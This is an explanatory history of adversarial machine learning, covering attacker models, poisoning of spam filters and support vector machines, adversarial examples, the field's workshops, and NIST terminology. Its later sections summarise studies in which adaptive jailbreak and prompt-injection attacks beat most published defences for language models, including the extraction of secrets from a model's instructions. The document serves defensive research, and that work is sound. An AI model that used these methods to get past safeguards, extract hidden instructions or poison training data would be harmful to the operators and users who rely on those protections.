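Researchers based their assumptions about the attacker's knowledge on a rule from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Under this rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key has to stay secret. Users can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a whole cipher system may take years.

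Huang and colleagues applied the principle to machine learning in 2011. They advised designers to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, as they had done for SpamBayes, whose source code was public. The features may be secret, but designers often choose standard ones that an attacker can guess. Keeping the training data secret is more realistic, because companies usually protect their users' data anyway, although a spammer knows at least the messages they sent themselves.

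A classifier has nothing that works quite like a cryptographic key. Its trained parameters come closest, but an attacker who collects similar data can train a substitute with similar parameters. If the defender retrains on fresh data of the same kind, the new classifier will probably resemble the old one, so the substitute remains useful.

An attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data can reconstruct the classifier exactly. Huang and colleagues also warned that a designer who always plans for such an attacker may reject systems that would be safe in practice, so they tested several levels of knowledge. In their attacks on the network traffic detector, an uninformed attacker added junk traffic at random, a locally informed attacker could see the traffic on one link, and a globally informed attacker knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. No real attacker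 could know that much, and they included this case only to show the limit of what an attacker could do. When the locally informed attacker increased average traffic on the links by 10%, the share of denial-of-service attacks that the detector missed rose from 3.67% to 28%.

Researchers now usually call these levels white-box (complete knowledge), grey-box (partial knowledge) and black-box (access only to the classifier's outputs). Biggio and Roli argued in 2017 that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Someone attacking a program that recognises animals in photographs knows that the inputs are pixels and that the training data contained pictures of animals. Someone attacking a malware detector has to know whether it analyses a program's code or its behaviour when run, because adding code that never runs doesn't change that behaviour.

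Huang and colleagues described the attacker's capability with two models. In the insertion model, the attacker can add a limited number of examples and write anything in them. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the examples, but only to a limited degree. The insertion model suits spam, since spammers write whole messages. The alteration model suits the traffic detector, because each data point covers a period when many other people also use the network. They measured the spam attack by the number of messages and the traffic attack by the amount of added traffic.

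The choice of features also limits what an attacker can do. No single word can have a huge effect on SpamBayes, but one message can contain tens of thousands of words, as in the dictionary attack. The traffic detector had only 54 features, one for each link, and an attacker could increase any of them up to the link's physical capacity. Senders can't fully control some parts of an email, such as its route and arrival time. An outsider can usually create only malicious examples, but an insider might also be able to alter harmless ones.

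### The evaluation procedure

Ordinary tests assume that training and test data follow the same distribution. Biggio, Fumera and Roli replaced them with a procedure in which the attack can change either set:

1. Describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and work out the best attack.
2. Specify how the attack changes the data. For each class y, the distribution of examples x becomes a mixture:

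   p(x | y) = P(attacked | y) · p(x | y, attacked) + P(not attacked | y) · p(x | y, not attacked)

The second component is the same as in the original data. To build the training and test sets, the evaluator draws a class for each example, then draws whether the attacker has manipulated it, and then picks an example at random from the matching original or simulated data. The evaluator trains the classifier on the training set, measures its performance on the test set, and repeats the process with a stronger attack.

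For example, if the attacker alters 20% of spam after training, a test set of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spams would contain about 1,000 altered spams, and the training set would be unchanged. If no examples are manipulated, the procedure is the same as an ordinary test.

The result is a curve of performance against attack strength, and the curves of two classifiers can cross. This can happen with the two five-word filters from the previous section. Both block a message when the weights of its words total more than 5. The first filter has weights of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the second has a weight of 2 for every word. Suppose 90 of 100 test spams contain all five words and the other ten contain only the word with a weight of 6 in the first filter. The spammer can disguise a limited number of words in each message.

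| Words disguised | Spam caught by the first filter | Spam caught by the second filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 90 |
| 2 | 0 | 90 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary test produces only the top row, where the first filter does better. The second filter does better if spammers can disguise one or two words, but neither is useful if they can disguise three.

### Spam, intrusions and fingerprints

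Biggio and colleagues tried the procedure on three applications. For spam, they imagined a designer choosing among eight filters: a support vector machine and a logistic regression classifier, each with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features. They trained the filters on 10,000 emails from 2007 and tested them on the next 10,000. The simulated spammer knew every weight and could insert or disguise up to a fixed number of words in each message. Because the filters were linear, the best attack was easy to find. The spammer went through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, disguising those that suggested spam and adding those that suggested legitimate mail, until it reached the limit.

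Without an attack, the eight filters performed almost equally well, so an ordinary test gave no reason to prefer one. Under attack, their results fell at very different rates. Each filter missed every spam once the spammer could change enough words, between 30 and 50 depending on the filter. At every weaker attack strength, logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly outperformed the others. The simulation changed lists of features rather than real emails, so it doesn't show whether the altered messages would still have worked as advertisements.

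For the intrusion detector, the simulated attack changed the ranking of the designer's options. The detector learned what normal packets look like from the frequencies of the 256 possible byte values, using a support vector machine trained only on normal traffic. The designer had to choose γ, a setting that determines how closely the boundary follows individual training examples. Biggio and colleagues trained the detector on 20,000 normal packets from one day and tested it on 20,000 from the next day plus 205 intrusions. The simulated attacker added packets with the same byte frequencies as the intrusions to the training data. An attacker could make such packets by shuffling the bytes of an intrusion, which leaves the frequencies unchanged but makes the packet harmless.

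With no attack, γ = 0.5 gave slightly better results than γ = 0.01. But γ = 0.01 did better when attack packets made up only about 1% of the training data, or roughly 200 packets, and its results hardly changed until the attacker supplied more than 30%. With γ = 0.5, the detector treated a small region around each training example as normal, including each planted packet, and the real intrusions fell inside the regions around the planted packets. With γ = 0.01, a scattered minority of examples had much less influence. γ = 0.01 is therefore the better choice, unless it is unrealistic for an attacker to supply 1% of the training data.

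In the third trial, Biggio and colleagues tested the belief that an attacker must fool every part of a combined system. They used the face and fingerprint scores of 517 people. In the simulated attack, an impostor claims to be a particular user and presents a perfect copy of that user's face or fingerprint, with the impostor's own for the other trait. To simulate the copy, the researchers replaced the impostor's score for that trait with a score from the genuine user.

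| Situation | Genuine users accepted | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No fake | 90% | 0.1% |
| Fake face | 90% | 10% |
| Fake fingerprint | 90% | About 70% |

Biggio and colleagues concluded that the combined system was no more secure than its separate parts, which seems a little too harsh. A fingerprint reader alone, set to accept 90% of genuine users, would also accept 90% of perfect copies, so checking the face stopped some impostors. But a designer who expected one impostor in a thousand to get in would be badly wrong. The assumption of perfect copies is pessimistic, as the researchers acknowledged, and actual fakes would probably succeed less often.

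These results apply only to the particular data and attacks tested. Biggio and colleagues called this an intrinsic limitation of their method. They contrasted the method with proofs of how much effort an attack takes, which need a full mathematical model that may be very hard to build for a real system. They also said the procedure gives only general guidance on simulating an attack. The designer still has to supply the attack, and a weak one will make any classifier look secure.

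### Searching for the most harmful training example

For a linear spam filter, the designer can find the best attack by sorting the weights. Poisoning a support vector machine is harder because every change to a planted example also changes the trained classifier. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov treated this as an optimisation problem and solved it approximately with a step-by-step search. To attack a classifier that separates the digits 7 and 1, the search goes as follows:

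1. Train the classifier on the clean data.
2. Copy an image of a 7, label it as a 1, and add it to the training data.
3. Calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the retrained classifier's total loss on a separate set of images.
4. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that increases this loss the most, and retrain.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss stops rising.

The third step would be very slow if the attacker had to retrain the classifier once for each of the 784 pixels. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov avoided this by using a formula that predicts how a support vector machine will respond to a small change in its training data. The formula works because the solution depends smoothly on the data as long as the same examples remain support vectors. This is also why the search has to take small steps.

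"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" (2012) tested the attack on three pairs of digits: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. Each classifier trained on 100 images, and the attacker used another 500 to guide the search for a damaging image to plant in the training data. In the paper's illustrative runs, a single planted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabelling one image without changing its pixels did far less damage. During the search, the images grew to resemble the digit on their false label. For instance, the bottom of a 7 straightened to look like a 1. In repeated trials with randomly chosen data, the error rate kept rising as the attacker planted more images, but it varied widely between trials.

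One image in a training set of 101 has far more influence than one in a set of many thousands, so these figures don't show that a single image could ruin a large classifier. The attacker also chose the label of the planted image and knew all the training data, although similar data might work instead. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov called control over labels an important practical limitation, since the users of a spam filter supply its labels. Turning the ideal set of features into a real input is easy for images but hard for email, and this difficulty hinders poisoning as much as evasion.

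The search can stop at an image that works better for the attacker than all similar images but worse than some very different one. The strongest attacker could therefore cause more errors than the test measures. Biggio and Roli say that testing with a white-box attacker, which knows everything about the classifier, gives an upper limit on the damage. This is true only if the simulated attacker also finds the best possible attack.

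### Attacks designed for a particular defence

A researcher who tests a new defence by repeating an old attack on the classifier learns only whether the defence stops that attack. A real attacker would study the defence and change tactics, so researchers use adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of the defence.

By 2020, simulating the attacker was the accepted way to test image classifiers, but many researchers did it poorly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen. The paper concludes that adaptive attacks can't be automated and must be carefully adjusted to each defence.

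Research on language models then largely went back to fixed tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined twelve defences against jailbreaks (where a user gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse) and prompt injection (where someone hides instructions in material the model reads). Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. They had usually tested with a fixed list of old attack prompts, or with a general search program not adapted to the defence.

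Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences against attackers who knew how the defences worked and had plenty of computing power. They used automated searches that generated a prompt, scored the result and tried to improve the prompt, and they held a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The twelve included special instructions to the model, extra training on known attacks, and separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs. One defence trained into the model had let through 2% of attacks in a fixed test, but an adaptive search succeeded against it 96% of the time.

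Another result bears directly on Kerckhoffs's principle. One of the defences ran the model a second time with a hidden prompt and looked for suspicious similarities between the two runs. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about this check and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked, so secrecy had provided some protection, but not much.

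The success rates aren't a ranking of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly used each defence's own test and chose the attack they thought would work best. They deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, so the results show that the defences can fail, but not how hard it would be for a typical attacker to break them. They still considered screening programs useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. On a selected set of cases, the human participants together succeeded in every case and the automated search in 69%, which partly supports the earlier view that adaptive attacks are hard to automate.

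Results from 2026 mostly confirm the gap between fixed and adaptive tests, though its size varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well in fixed tests. The adaptive tests used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the rate for ordinary cases may be lower. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks automatically, more than doubled the success rate against the DRIFT defence on all three models tested. The rates stayed low, rising from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 0.3% to 1.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Against some weak defences, the generated attacks did worse than the fixed ones.

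*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks by a language model that learned from its failures. The attacker tried to make other models reveal secrets in their instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is an unusually favourable case for a filter, because the defender knows the secrets in advance. It would be much harder to write a rule that recognises every harmful answer or every action a user didn't want.

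Other defences also work outside the model, for example by using a separate program to control its actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that most of the evidence for these defences still came from fixed tests. Some developers had tested their own systems with adaptive attacks, but nobody had applied a standard, independent adaptive test to the whole group.

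Some researchers now build adaptive testing into their work from the start. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), every figure comes from an attacker who knows the defence, except for one defence that the researchers say they lacked the resources to test this way. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents that its developers attacked again after completing it. They gave the attacker the same number of attempts as before, with three rounds of refinement. The guard lowered the success rate of attacks on private data from 43.3% to 8.3%. For attacks that tampered with a task's specification, the rate fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%. An attacker with more rounds might succeed more often with both kinds of attack.

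## The workshops and seminars that formed a field, 2007 to 2012

Three groups produced most of the frameworks described so far. At Berkeley, Barreno and Nelson worked with Anthony Joseph and Doug Tygar on the taxonomy and the attacks on SpamBayes. At Cagliari, Biggio, Fumera and Fabio Roli developed the evaluation procedure. Pavel Laskov, who worked at a Fraunhofer research institute in Berlin and at the University of Tübingen, calculated with Kloft how much effort certain attacks take. Between 2007 and 2012, a few workshops, a journal issue and a five-day seminar brought these groups together.

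Researchers who had met earlier to discuss machine learning and security mostly treated learning as a better way to detect attacks. Chan and Lippmann (2006), who edited a set of papers on the subject for the Journal of Machine Learning Research, counted two workshops, in 2003 and 2004, and two edited books.

### A workshop and a journal issue

In December 2007, Richard Lippmann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Laskov ran a workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. According to its announcement, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, they wanted to compare security applications, look for common problems and solutions, and start a conversation between security and machine learning researchers. They also wanted to determine whether machine learning could work well against adversaries, which they still considered an open question even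 though spam filters had been learning from their users' mail for five years.

The following month, they invited papers for a special issue of the journal Machine Learning. In the call, *CfP: MLJ Special Issue* (Laskov, 2008), they wrote that earlier work had found both attacks on particular applications and algorithms that were robust in certain scenarios, such as the deletion of features. They wanted more general theory. Their questions included how much effort an attacker needs to evade or subvert a learner, and how much accuracy a defender has to give up for robustness.

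The issue took much longer than planned. Laskov and Lippmann had promised final decisions by 22 August 2008, but the paper on the taxonomy by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, which arrived in April 2008, did not gain acceptance until April 2010. The issue came out later that year with four papers. The Berkeley paper was the most general, and the others each dealt with a narrower problem:

- Ofer Dekel, Ohad Shamir and Lin Xiao designed classifiers that tolerate missing or corrupted features, the problem Globerson and Roweis had worked on in 2006.
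- Yingbo Song and colleagues showed that programs which rewrite malicious code can produce versions that get past intrusion detectors and antivirus software.
- Jacob Abernethy, Olivier Chapelle and Carlos Castillo proposed ways to detect web pages built to manipulate search engine rankings.

### Open problems at AISec

In 2008 the ACM's main computer security conference added a workshop on artificial intelligence and security, called AISec. Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues (2008) proposed a research programme there in *Open problems in the security of learning*. They called for bounds on what an attacker can and cannot do to a learning system, studies of how much different kinds of information and influence help the attacker, and new techniques for secure learning.

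Researchers soon derived bounds for attacks on simple learners. By 2010, Kloft and Laskov had one for poisoning a detector's average, and the Berkeley group had one for evading classifiers with convex regions.

Work on how much attackers gain from their capabilities has mostly produced measurements that each apply to one system, such as those from the focused attacks on SpamBayes. There still seems to be no general way to predict, for example, how much a copy of the training data would help someone attack a new model. The request for secure learning techniques remains the furthest from being met, since adaptive attacks still defeated most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025.

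AISec continued to publish the field's general papers. Laskov and Kloft presented their framework for proving limits on attacks there in a four-page paper in 2009. Huang and colleagues published the paper that added privacy to the taxonomy there in 2011.

A 2010 workshop at the European machine learning conference ECML PKDD covered both privacy and security. Nelson and colleagues contributed a paper on open problems in classifier evasion. Two of the five editors of the proceedings, Christos Dimitrakakis and Aikaterini Mitrokotsa, later attended the 2012 Dagstuhl seminar.

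### Doubts about learning and about the attacker

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, of the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, asked why researchers had published so much on detecting intrusions with machine learning while network operators used so little of it. They concluded that intrusion detection was unusually hard for machine learning. Machine learning works best at recognising things similar to its training examples, but operators wanted anomaly detectors to find new kinds of attack. Normal traffic also varies enormously, good test data is scarce, and an operator told that a connection is "abnormal" still doesn't know whether it is dangerous.

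Mistakes also create a lot of work. Suppose a network carries 10 million connections a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal connections raises 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. At one minute per alarm, checking them all would take 168 hours of work every day. The spam filter in the earlier example of 10,000 messages had the same false positive rate, but 3,900 of the 3,906 messages it blocked were spam, because spam is much more common than intrusions.

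This criticism applies more to intrusion detectors than to spam filters, which train on plenty of examples of both spam and legitimate mail. Sommer and Paxson did not reject machine learning for intrusion detection, but they advised researchers to choose a narrow task, state which threats they had in mind, and find out what a detector had learned.

They also thought that attacks on the learner mattered less in practice than the Berkeley taxonomy might suggest. Exploiting the details of a particular learner takes time and expertise, and most attackers looked for any vulnerable site. Operators of ordinary networks therefore had more urgent problems than a patient opponent who knew the algorithm.

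The evidence from spam mostly supported them, since Mason had not seen spammers use the dictionary attack. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), four of whose six authors worked in industry, made the same point about more recent systems in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They wrote that abundant evidence showed attackers using simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that security practitioners had therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial attacks.

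Researchers who assume a worst-case attacker reasonably answer that attackers use simple tactics for as long as those work. A defender who blocks them gives the attacker a reason to try something harder, and a difficult attack becomes easy to repeat once someone has written a program that carries it out. Records of past attacks are a good guide to what a company should fix first, but a designer needs simulations or proofs to judge how a system will hold up after the easy attacks have stopped working.

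### The Dagstuhl seminar

Twenty-nine researchers attended a five-day seminar in September 2012 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science conference centre in south-west Germany. Joseph and Tygar from Berkeley, Roli from Cagliari and Laskov from Tübingen organised the seminar. Nelson, who had moved from Berkeley to Tübingen, coordinated it. The seminar's page, Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012), also lists Lippmann, Lowd, Biggio and Fumera as participants, along with people from Google, Microsoft, SoundCloud and Germany's federal office for information security. A German radio programme titled "The computer strikes back" covered the seminar.

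The three groups had already begun to work together. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov published their poisoning attack on support vector machines in 2012. In 2013 a larger team from Cagliari and Tübingen published *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, and six of its eight authors had been at Dagstuhl.

The seminar had 22 invited talks, which Joseph and colleagues summarised in a report, and three working groups. One group discussed how security practitioners used learning, another how to make learning secure, and the third where else secure learning might be useful. Participants repeatedly discussed the unease about machine learning among people who worked in security. Sommer and Paxson had described a similar problem and proposed similar remedies. Participants wanted methods that people could understand and trust, and human operators who could guide the learning process, interpret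 its results and prevent unintended consequences. They also wanted a proper definition of a secure learner and benchmarks to measure its security.

The organisers and Nelson then wrote a 30-page manifesto, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security (Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop 12371)* (Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, 2013), which set priorities for research. These included detecting attacks and analysing malicious software. The top priority among questions of method was developing formal approaches with provable security guarantees. The manifesto also listed uses outside traditional computer security where someone might try to mislead a learner, such as plagiarism detection, authorship identification, copyright enforcement, sentiment analysis and computer vision.

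The manifesto's list of new applications held up well. It mentioned computer vision mainly because of biometrics, but within a few years image classifiers of every kind had become the field's main test case. Researchers in authorship identification now try to tell which language model wrote a piece of code, which probably nobody at Dagstuhl expected.

The priority on provable guarantees has been only partly met. Such guarantees exist for some simple learners and for networks that take a vote, but not for most systems in use. Laskov and Biggio returned to Dagstuhl in 2022 to run another seminar with Nicholas Carlini and Konrad Rieck. In the seminar's report, *Security of Machine Learning (Dagstuhl Seminar 22281)*, Biggio, Carlini and colleagues (2023) wrote that there was still no comprehensive theory of secure machine learning and no method for designing it. They were still asking how to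 formalise robustness and what kind of guarantee to expect. They also asked whether people could trust the explanations produced by new methods that researchers had developed to make models more transparent.

The number of benchmarks has grown, but this has not made results reliable. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found widespread mistakes in the design and evaluation of learning systems. Rieck, who had attended the 2012 seminar, was a co-author.

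Language models have made the remaining problems harder. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) points out that the early problems were well defined. For an image classifier, a researcher could let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels and count the errors. The field struggled to solve even those problems, and the paper warns that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, the report of a later Dagstuhl seminar, calls existing methods insufficient for general-purpose, often proprietary models that anyone can talk to.

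### AISec in 2025 and 2026

AISec still takes place every year alongside the ACM conference, and much of its programme now concerns language models. Five of the 24 papers listed in AISec's *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025) were about jailbreaks or prompt injection, and three were about unlearning, which means removing the influence of some of the training data from a trained model. The prize for best paper went to a study of phishing emails, a subject that would have fitted into the first workshop. The reviewers included Laskov, by then at the University of Liechtenstein, and several researchers from Cagliari.

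The next workshop, in The Hague on 15 November 2026, separated the use of AI for security from the security of AI. The programme in AISec's *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026) listed 15 posters on using AI for security and 24 on securing AI. One of the two prize-winning papers used prompt injection to defend against language models that carry out cyberattacks.

The organisers also accepted benchmark papers as a separate category for the first time, 14 years after participants at Dagstuhl asked for benchmarks. Both runners-up for the prizes presented a benchmark. The call for papers still listed spam detection and robust statistics, but it had a new group of topics on AI safety, including models that hide their abilities or only appear to share their developers' goals.

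In one of the two keynote talks, Boris Köpf of Microsoft described a way to secure AI agents without relying on the model to recognise an attack. The system labels each piece of data by how confidential and trustworthy it is, tracks the labels as the agent works, and applies fixed rules about where the data may go and what it may influence. Köpf objected to defences that offer no firm assurance, much as the organisers of the 2012 seminar had. The participants at Dagstuhl had wanted to involve human operators more closely, but Köpf argued that asking people to approve every important action defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent.

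## How the early vocabulary reached today's papers and standards

In *Wild Patterns*, their 2017 history of the field, Biggio and Roli still sorted attacks into causative and exploratory, but noted that people more commonly called the two kinds poisoning and evasion. The glossary of NIST's current guide to attacks on machine learning has no entry for either older term.

"Poisoning" directly replaced "causative", but no single word replaced "exploratory", which had covered both probing a model and evading it. "Evasion" refers only to disguising inputs. Attacks that collect information now have their own names, such as model extraction (copying a model, or part of it, by sending it queries), model inversion (reconstructing something typical of the training data, such as a user's face) and membership inference. Biggio and Roli listed extraction and inversion separately from evasion, although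 all three are exploratory by their definition.

### A fresh start with images

In 2013 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy and colleagues were trying to find out what image-recognition networks had learned, not how to protect them. They looked for the smallest change to an image x that would make a network f give a different answer:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here d measures the distance between the original image and the altered one, x′. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group expected large changes to the object or its background, but people could barely see the changes the search found. The group called the altered images adversarial examples.

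In the same year the team from Cagliari and Tübingen independently developed a similar method for attacking malware detectors. They fixed the largest change the attacker could make, d_max, and looked for the input within that limit that the classifier would most confidently accept as harmless:

minimise g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

The function g is the classifier's score for "harmful". In both methods, the attacker uses the gradient, which shows how a small change to each feature would affect the network's output.

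The team had a particular reason to try this, because two of its members, Nedim Šrndić and Laskov, had built a detector for malicious PDF files that seemed hard to evade. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files past a nonlinear support vector machine. They suggested that the nonlinear boundary itself made the detector robust, but the attack they had designed suited linear classifiers. The gradient attack also worked on nonlinear ones, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that detectors like theirs were vulnerable.

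Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy then introduced a much faster attack, the fast gradient sign method, in a paper they presented in 2015. It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Every pixel changes by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the network's loss, and the effects add up. Suppose a linear classifier takes 784 pixels as input, each with brightness between 0 and 1, and its weights have an average size of 0.5. Changing each pixel by 0.01 can move the score by 784 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 3.92. Someone attacking an image can use every feature at once, whereas a spammer has to choose a few important words to keep the message readable.

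Researchers in deep learning adopted the new term, and many of them treated Szegedy's paper as the beginning of the subject.

### The argument of "Wild Patterns"

Biggio and Roli wrote that the primary misconception about adversarial machine learning concerns its start date, which "is not 2014". They traced the field to the spam filter attacks of Dalvi and colleagues and of Lowd and Meek. They also mentioned earlier work by Tsutomu Matsumoto and colleagues, who had fooled fingerprint readers with fakes made from plastic-like materials. The 2007 NIPS workshop, the journal issue that followed it and the Dagstuhl seminar were further evidence of an established field.

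Biggio and Roli's more serious complaint was that researchers were unknowingly repeating old work. For example, attackers had broken a defence called distillation by training a substitute classifier, crafting attacks against it, and using those attacks on the original. The team from Cagliari and Tübingen had demonstrated the same approach in 2013. Biggio and Roli also compared adversarial training to the filter that Dalvi and colleagues built in 2004. That comparison is looser, because the 2004 filter calculated how a spammer would respond to a known classifier, while adversarial training generates attacks on the network as it learns.

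Biggio and Roli also objected to the idea that an adversarial example should involve the smallest possible change. Szegedy's group had good reason to look for small changes, since they wanted to know how sensitive networks were. But a real attacker has no reason to stop just past the decision boundary and will usually prefer an input that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. Biggio and Roli argued that testing with the smallest changes therefore gives guarantees only against an average level of attack. This seems overstated, because a researcher who knows the smallest successful change for every input can work out how many inputs fail at each attack strength. Their stronger evidence is that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used high-confidence attacks to defeat several defences against minimal changes.

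The claim that spam research came first is convincing for evasion as a problem and for the basic methods of studying it. But work on deep networks also revealed a weakness that the spam researchers had not faced. People choose the features in a spam filter, but a deep network learns its own, and two images that look almost identical to a person can have very different learned features.

Biggio and Roli give the example of iCub, a humanoid robot whose vision system was tested by researchers at Cagliari. In this system, a deep network extracts features from an image and a support vector machine uses them to recognise 28 kinds of object. Small changes to a picture of laundry detergent made the system classify it as a cup. The researchers then added a rule that rejected any image whose features were too far from those of the training images. This helped against small changes but not against larger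 ones, which made an image's features indistinguishable from those of the class the attacker had chosen, even though the image still looked nothing like that class. No classifier that receives only those features can tell the two apart, so the designer has to retrain or redesign the deeper layers of the network.

Nelson had earlier imagined spam that matched normal mail on every property a filter measured. The filter's designer could at least see which properties it measured and add better ones.

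Later researchers also attacked models with physical objects. NIST describes printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that make a classifier misread road signs. It also reports that recent attacks on networks whose inner workings are hidden typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Lowd and Meek's attacks on spam filters typically needed at least ten times as many, but they were designed to find a message that got past the filter with close to the fewest possible changes.

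### From surveys to official guidance

A second survey connected the security and deep learning literatures. In *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and two colleagues organised attacks and defences around a system's attack surface, all the points where an attacker can interfere with it. They also proved that security or privacy often conflicts with accuracy when a system has finite capacity and so can represent only a limited range of rules.

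The word-counting filter, which blocks messages with more than 5 suspicious words, illustrates the conflict. If spammers can disguise two words, a spam message with 6 arrives with only 4 that the filter can detect. To block it, the filter has to lower its cut-off to 3, and it then also blocks legitimate messages with 4 or 5. This filter can't separate the two kinds of message, but one that used more information than a word count might.

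NIST's first attempt at a common vocabulary was a draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. *Wild Patterns* was one of its five main sources, and the draft listed the Berkeley papers of 2006, 2010 and 2011 as additional sources. The draft divided attacks into those on training and those on testing, and used the name "oracle" for attacks that extract information from a trained model. It treated consequences separately from attacks, because the consequences depend on the defences and may differ from what the attacker intended.

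NIST replaced this draft with a new one in 2023, published the finished report in January 2024 and revised it in March 2025. In the revision, NIST reorganised the material on generative models and added an index of attacks. The revised edition was still the latest on NIST's website in November 2026. The guidance is voluntary and sets no legal standard, but NIST intends it to inform future standards.

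The table compares the two Berkeley papers with *Wild Patterns*, which appeared in a journal in 2018, and the 2025 NIST edition.

| | Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | Huang and colleagues, 2011 | Biggio and Roli, 2018 | NIST, 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack on training** | Causative | Causative | Causative, or poisoning | Poisoning | New name; now includes tampering with the model itself |
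| **Attack on a trained model** | Exploratory | Exploratory | Exploratory, or evasion | Evasion, privacy attacks and energy-latency attacks | One category became several |
| **Integrity** | Harmful inputs accepted (false negatives) | The same | Errors that leave normal operation intact | Outputs that serve the attacker's aim | Same name; no longer limited to false negatives |
| **Availability** | So many errors that the system is unusable | The same | Errors that disrupt normal operation | Loss of timely and reliable access | Same name; no longer requires errors |
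| **Privacy** | Not a category | Secrets of the system's users | Secrets of the users or the model | Restricted or proprietary information, including the model's weights | Added in 2011, then widened |
| **Breadth** | Targeted or indiscriminate | The same | The same, plus a separate axis for the choice of wrong answer | No separate axis | The axis disappeared but the words remain |
| **Attacker's knowledge** | Not an axis | Several levels, chosen for each experiment | White-box, grey-box or black-box | The same three levels | Became a standard part of the description |
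| **Misuse** | Not a category | Not a category | Not a category | Bypassing limits on what a generative model may produce | New |

### How the NIST categories differ

NIST has returned to a definition of availability close to the one in US law. This definition covers attacks that cause no errors, such as energy-latency attacks, which send a network inputs that make it use far more time and electricity than usual. These are exploratory attacks on availability. Barreno and colleagues had found no example of this combination involving a learner, though they came close to the idea when they imagined overloading a slow spam filter with images. *Wild Patterns* also left the cell for this combination empty in its table.

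NIST has also largely merged two things that the 2006 taxonomy treated as independent, the breadth of an attack and the harm it does. It describes availability poisoning as indiscriminate damage to the whole model, and integrity poisoning as affecting only a few chosen inputs or inputs that carry a trigger. The focused attack on SpamBayes, which blocked one legitimate email, would therefore probably count as an integrity violation today, although Barreno and colleagues listed it under availability.

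Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter so that their later malicious mail would go undetected. NIST cites this as a real case, but its chapter on poisoning covers availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning, and none of these describes an attempt to get malicious mail in general past a filter that otherwise keeps working. The older scheme, which classifies attacks along independent axes, describes this one more clearly as a causative, indiscriminate attack on integrity.

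NIST is clearer about labels, which the early taxonomy did not cover. It lists six capabilities for attacks on predictive systems: control of the training data, the model, the test data or the source code, the ability to send queries, and a "label limit". Under a label limit, the attacker can't choose the labels of the training examples, and NIST calls poisoning under this limit "clean-label". The dictionary attack of 2008 fits this definition because the victim labelled the messages as spam.

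For predictive systems, NIST divides a model's life into a training stage and a deployment stage, much as the Berkeley group did. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, but the 2006 attack on Polygraph by Newsome, Karp and Song also required both.

Later accounts have also changed other details of the early work. NIST cites Kearns and Li as an early instance of evasion, but their adversary could alter only training examples. NIST also describes the Berkeley attacks on SpamBayes as white-box attacks by someone who knew the training data, but the dictionary attack needed no knowledge of the victim's mail. It expands RONI as "Region of Non-Interest" instead of "Reject On Negative Impact".

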